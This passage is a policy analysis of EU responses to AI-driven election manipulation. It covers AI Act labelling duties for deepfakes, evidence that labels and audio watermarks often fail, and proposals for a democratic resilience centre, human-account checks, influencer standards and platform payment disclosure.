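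Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission counts bots on social networks among these systems, and expects AI agents to disclose on whose behalf they act. A bot that posts but never replies to anyone would probably fall outside this duty. Its posts would need labels only if they were deepfakes or unreviewed texts on matters of public interest.

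This also limits what the committee can expect from the AI Office. The office facilitated the drafting of the Code, according to PPC Land (2026), and can inspect and fine the companies it supervises. It could press a large AI company to put stronger marks on cloned voices, but the AI Act does not allow it to fine an outside agency or a foreign operation that only uses the company's tool, because national authorities supervise those deployers.

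### Whether marks survive and labels change minds

Tests on platforms suggest that marks often fail to reach viewers. In *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with provenance metadata, on eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where viewers had to look for it. In a larger audit the same year by Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, platforms correctly labelled about 30% of 516 posts of AI-made images and videos. Both tests took place before Article 50 applied, so labelling may have improved since. Neither test focused on audio.

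In *How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, Wen and colleagues (2025) reproduced nine audio watermarking schemes and tried to remove the marks with 22 types of attack, including ordinary signal distortion and processing with AI. No scheme withstood all of them. A watermark may well survive an ordinary repost, but a foreign operation can try several methods until one removes it.

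In two experiments for *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg and colleagues showed misleading AI-generated images to a total of 7,579 Americans. Every label they tested reduced belief in the claims, but labels that only disclosed the use of AI, which is all Article 50 requires, did little to change how likely people said they were to engage with the posts.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found a more worrying result in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Their three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, used deepfake videos of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. The confession still influenced many of the participants who were warned that the video was fake, including people who believed the warning. Similarly, in the example of the cloned voice, a voter might accept the label and still think worse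 of the candidate. Voters who already have firm views of a candidate may react less than the participants did.

Labelling only some deepfakes might make the unlabelled ones more convincing. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found a similar effect with fact-checkers' warnings on headlines. In an experiment with 5,271 participants, false headlines without a warning seemed slightly more accurate when other headlines carried one. It is uncertain whether AI labels have the same effect, but voters who get used to seeing labels on deepfakes could reasonably take a missing label as a sign that a recording is real.

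Labelling is therefore a sensible rule for agencies, parties and media that an authority can identify and fine, but a weak defence against the foreign operations that worry the committee most, and another labelling duty would not change that. The clearer distinction the committee wants between synthetic and authentic content depends more on whether platforms can detect unlabelled fakes and whether a candidate can quickly show that a recording is false.

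## The new rules and bodies the committee asked for

The committee wants a permanent European centre to connect the many EU and national bodies that now share the work of spotting manipulation campaigns and warning other countries. A campaign may run on several platforms and in several countries at once, so checking one platform or labelling one recording may not show that its parts are connected. The committee also asked for new rules on human accounts, influencers and payments, and for more money.

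These demands differ a good deal in what they would take:

| Demand | Gap it is meant to close | What it would take | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent resilience centre | Scattered warning systems, and a centre that a later Commission could close | A new legal act | Commission proposes; Parliament and Council adopt |
| Checks that a human is behind an account | Bot networks that imitate public support | An amendment to the DSA if checks are to be compulsory | Commission, Parliament and Council; platforms alone for voluntary checks |
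| Standards for influencers | Political influence without editorial rules | A voluntary code, or an amendment to media or consumer law | Influencers and platforms for a code; the EU's lawmakers for binding rules |
| Yearly disclosure of platforms' payments | Outsiders cannot see who earns money from disinformation | Probably an amendment to the DSA | Commission, Parliament and Council |
| A levy on those who damage the information space | The centre has no secure income | A new act, with unanimity if the levy is a tax | Commission and national governments above all |
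| Core funding for media, fact-checkers and civil society | Weak finances | Money in the EU budget | Parliament and Council |
| A clear role for civil society in the centre | Uncertainty about its stakeholder platform | A Commission decision | Commission |

### The resilience centre

The Commission opened the European Centre for Democratic Resilience in February 2026 as a hub for existing networks, such as the Rapid Alert System, which EU institutions and governments use to exchange information on FIMI. According to Mediafax, the centre's tasks include early warning and coordinating responses. The centre cannot give orders to platforms or governments. Under the Commission's plan, it grows through "Member States' voluntary participation" and respects the independence of national bodies.

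If Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, finds a network of fake accounts that also posts in another country's language, it can share the finding. But the other government may do nothing with it, and has good reason not to act if it benefits from the accounts. Tobé, the rapporteur, also fears that some member states will not work closely enough with the centre, according to The Brussels Times. Loiseau, the committee's chair, worries that the centre will remain a "symbolic front" for the Commission's communication efforts, and plans to visit it to find out.

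The committee wants a legal act to make the centre a structurally autonomous EU body, so that it outlasts the current Commission, whose term ends in late 2029. According to EPD, Parliament would be represented in the centre's governance and receive regular reports. The committee also wants the centre to help write EU definitions of the elements of democratic resilience. Alexandersson lists a separate budget, a governing structure in which member states are represented, and links to EUvsDisinfo (the EU's public database of pro-Kremlin disinformation) and the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers.

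Legal status would make the centre harder to close, but getting a reluctant government to share what it knows would require a specific duty in the act, such as a national contact point that must answer an alert within a fixed number of hours. Governments would probably resist such a duty because national security remains their responsibility under the EU treaties.

The choice of treaty article could also decide whether the act passes. The EU's cybersecurity agency is based on the internal market article, which requires only a qualified majority of governments, while its Fundamental Rights Agency is based on a residual article, now Article 352, which requires unanimity. A centre for democratic resilience does not obviously serve the internal market. If its supporters had to use Article 352, any government could veto the law, including the one they most wanted to bind.

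### Checking for a human without asking for a name

The Commission's plan includes a milder version of the human checks the committee wants. The Commission would explore voluntary verification tools, such as an icon showing that an account belongs to a real person, with the companies that signed the disinformation code. The plan suggests using the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app that lets people prove facts about themselves. Every member state is due to offer the wallet by the end of 2026.

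In such a check, the platform requests confirmation from the wallet that its owner is a real person. The wallet sends the confirmation with a code that is different for every platform, and the platform stores the code. If the same code is linked to 500 accounts, the platform can tell that one person registered them all, but not who that person is. A network of 10,000 accounts would need thousands of cooperative people, and recruiting them would be much harder than getting 10,000 email addresses.

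However, the check proves only that a person opened the account. That person can rent it out or let an AI agent write every post. People outside the EU may have no wallet, although many of them have legitimate reasons to discuss European politics.

A more basic weakness of the voluntary version is that the operator of a bot network will not volunteer. An icon would mostly mark honest users, and voters might come to suspect everyone without one of being a bot, including the dissidents whose anonymity the committee wants to protect. Compulsory checks would reach the bots but put far more identity data at risk. A reasonable middle course would be to require a check only when an account behaves like part of a coordinated network. A platform can already do this as a measure against systemic risk. Making it a general duty would require the EU to amend the DSA, which the Commission must evaluate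 by 17 November 2027 anyway.

### Influencers and the money behind posts

EPD reports that the committee proposed a framework for influencers "similar to journalistic standards", along with transparency about sponsorship and other income. The Commission plans a voluntary network of influencers that would spread knowledge of the existing rules.

Some of those rules are already strict. The EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, bans ads from sponsors outside the EU in the three months before a vote and requires political ads to carry a label naming the sponsor. An influencer who takes a party's money for a campaign post therefore already has to disclose it, so the problem is mainly enforcement. Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU when the regulation took effect, which gives parties more reason to pay influencers and authorities more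 reason to check them.

The regulation does not cover creators who have no sponsor. Suppose someone invents stories about electoral fraud and the platform shares advertising income at €3 per thousand views. Five million views would earn the creator €15,000, with no sponsor to disclose because nobody paid for the message. To address this gap, the committee demands that platforms publish their payments at least once a year.

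The usefulness of disclosure depends on how detailed it is. Researchers would learn almost nothing from a single total for all of Europe, but a list of every creator's earnings would intrude on thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. Platforms could instead publish totals for each country and state how much went to accounts that they later removed for manipulation. Annual figures would arrive too late for the campaign in question, but they would show whether a platform had kept paying manipulators while saying it was fighting them. In its plan, the Commission promises indicators of what platforms do to cut off such income, but a company outside the disinformation code would not have to supply them.

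Journalistic standards are harder to apply to influencers. In many member states journalists largely regulate themselves through press councils, so a framework modelled on them could be a code that influencers join voluntarily. Binding rules would need to define who counts as an influencer. A commentator with two million followers who makes a living from political videos is easy to classify. A nurse with 3,000 followers who campaigns against a hospital closure is harder to classify, and should not have to follow editorial standards to campaign. Duties to disclose payment and correct clear errors would be fairly easy to justify for the commentator, but a duty of balance would be harder to justify because newspapers are free to take sides.

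### The levy and the wider bill

The committee raised the possibility of applying the "polluter pays" principle to organisations whose operations harm the information space, and using the income to increase the centre's budget. This is the least developed of its main demands. A Russian troll farm clearly causes such harm but will not pay. Charging a large platform, which can pay, would require somebody to decide how much harm it caused, and a levy based on the content of lawful posts would amount to a charge on speech.

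A flat fee avoids that decision, and the DSA already has one. Very large platforms pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee of at most 0.05% of their worldwide net income. For a company with a net income of €4 billion, this is up to €2 million. The money covers the cost of supervision, so the Commission cannot simply redirect it to the centre. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong type of legal act. A new tax to fund the EU budget would be even harder to introduce, because every government would have to agree to it and every member state would have to ratify it.

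A line in the ordinary EU budget would be simpler and would not give the centre a financial interest in finding polluters, but the centre would then compete for money with the committee's other requests, including operating grants for civil society and core funding for media and fact-checkers in the EU's external programme. The FPÖ says a plenary majority also supported using EU money for media outside the Union, even to fill gaps left by withdrawn US funds. The party sees this as Brussels buying influence over information abroad. That objection would be weaker if independent panels awarded the grants and published their reasons.

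### Whether voluntary measures have failed

Quaritsch counts about 50 actions in the Commission's plan, while Euronews found few concrete measures in it. Both are fair, because many of the actions are networks, guidance and toolkits. On AI in elections, for example, the Commission promised to issue guidance and encourage political parties to make voluntary commitments. According to the EPP Group, Tobé welcomed the plan but said it does not yet match the "scale and urgency" of the threats.

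In *Assessing the Commission's Communication*, an expert briefing for the committee from December 2025, Bressanelli also found that the plan puts enforcement and guidance ahead of new legislation and that parts of it are voluntary. He notes that risks peak before elections. This supports having staff and procedures ready before a campaign starts, but it does not show whether they must belong to an autonomous body.

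The October study by Bressanelli and colleagues separated regulatory gaps from implementation issues, a useful distinction for assessing the committee's list. Disclosure of platform payments would fill a regulatory gap, since no existing rule clearly requires what the committee wants. Compulsory human checks would also fill one, though they would intrude more on privacy. Hidden sponsorship of influencers is mostly an implementation issue. The centre falls between the two categories, because the alert systems exist but nothing compels a government to use them well.

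Supporters of binding rules say that non-binding measures are not enough. They have decent evidence for this in the case of the disinformation code, because X left it in 2023 and the other signatories could not prevent that. They have much less evidence in the case of the centre, which was only a few months old when Parliament voted, too early to know whether voluntary participation had failed. The case for a legal act rests on a prediction that some governments will not cooperate. The prediction is plausible, and the Commission could test it by publishing which member states take part and how quickly they respond to alerts.

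### Who would control the centre

The FPÖ's Petra Steger asks who will control the controllers. The committee wants the centre to report regularly to Parliament. This is better than the present arrangement but incomplete, because the parties that supported the centre would also hold a majority among the MEPs questioning it.

The centre cannot currently remove posts or fine anyone, so Steger's description of it as a control apparatus goes too far. Alexandersson describes a more realistic route to control, in which the EU funds or recognises fact-checkers, the centre's networks circulate their assessments, and private platforms use those assessments to decide what to show or moderate. No official would have ordered anything, so an affected user would struggle to find a decision to appeal. A legal act could limit this by confining the centre to cases of coordinated deception and barring it from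 rating lawful opinions. This is a good argument for an act, but neither side has emphasised it.

Beata Szydło, a former Polish prime minister, makes a more moderate objection in the ECR Group's *Defending democracy starts with respecting democratic responsibility*. She accepts that Russia, China and others are trying to weaken European societies, but argues that cooperation must not gradually replace national responsibility with "new Brussels structures". The Commission can reply that participation in the centre is voluntary, but that reply is harder for the committee to use because it wants to give the centre a binding basis.

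Supporters of the centre also worry about who might run it. TEPSA's *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience* (2026), a brief from a network of European research institutes, distinguishes constructive criticism from illiberal attacks on the Democracy Shield, but warns that illiberal forces could co-opt it. Autonomy would protect the centre from a hostile future Commission. But a governing board that includes every member state would give a seat to a government that spreads disinformation, so the board would need rules to stop a member from blocking an alert about its own conduct.

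A new body would also not help finish the open DSA cases. The Commission already has the powers to decide the cases on TikTok and Meta, and platforms would learn more about their duties from a decision than from further coordination meetings. The two tasks need not compete, since the centre is meant to detect campaigns while the DSA team builds cases against companies. But if money or staff are short, the Commission should prioritise finishing the cases.

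### What has followed since September 2026

The Commission's formal answer to the September resolution is not due until mid-December, so it is too early to treat the lack of one as a refusal. Readers can look for the reply in the Legislative Observatory, Parliament's public database of procedures.

The demands about influencers could be met without a separate law, through the Digital Fairness Act or the revision of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive. The Digital Fairness Act is a consumer protection law that the Commission had scheduled for late 2026, and it is meant to deal with influencer marketing, among other things. Both were in preparation before Parliament voted, so appearing after the vote would not by itself make either one a response to the committee.

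On 12 November 2026 Parliament returned to AI and elections in a broader resolution on AI and the EU's institutions. It passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Members called for a reform of European electoral law and for regular parliamentary assessments of how AI affects political communication and elections. They also want to add protection of a person's identity and likeness to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

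A right to one's likeness would matter to the candidate with the cloned voice, because the AI Act requires only a label. But adding it to the Charter would require a treaty change, which every member state must ratify. Even then, the Charter mainly binds public authorities, so the candidate would probably still need an ordinary law to act against a campaign agency. Electoral reform faces a similar obstacle, because all governments must agree to the proposal Parliament drafts and the member states must then approve it. The reform would cover elections to the European Parliament but not national ones such as Romania's.

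The same resolution proposes a "European Parliament AI observatory", an administrative unit that would help committees evaluate AI laws after they take effect and study how AI affects democratic processes. Parliament can set this up itself, and members want it to be budget-neutral. The observatory could start with Article 50 of the AI Act by checking how many deepfakes in the next campaigns were labelled and what the authorities did about the unlabelled ones.
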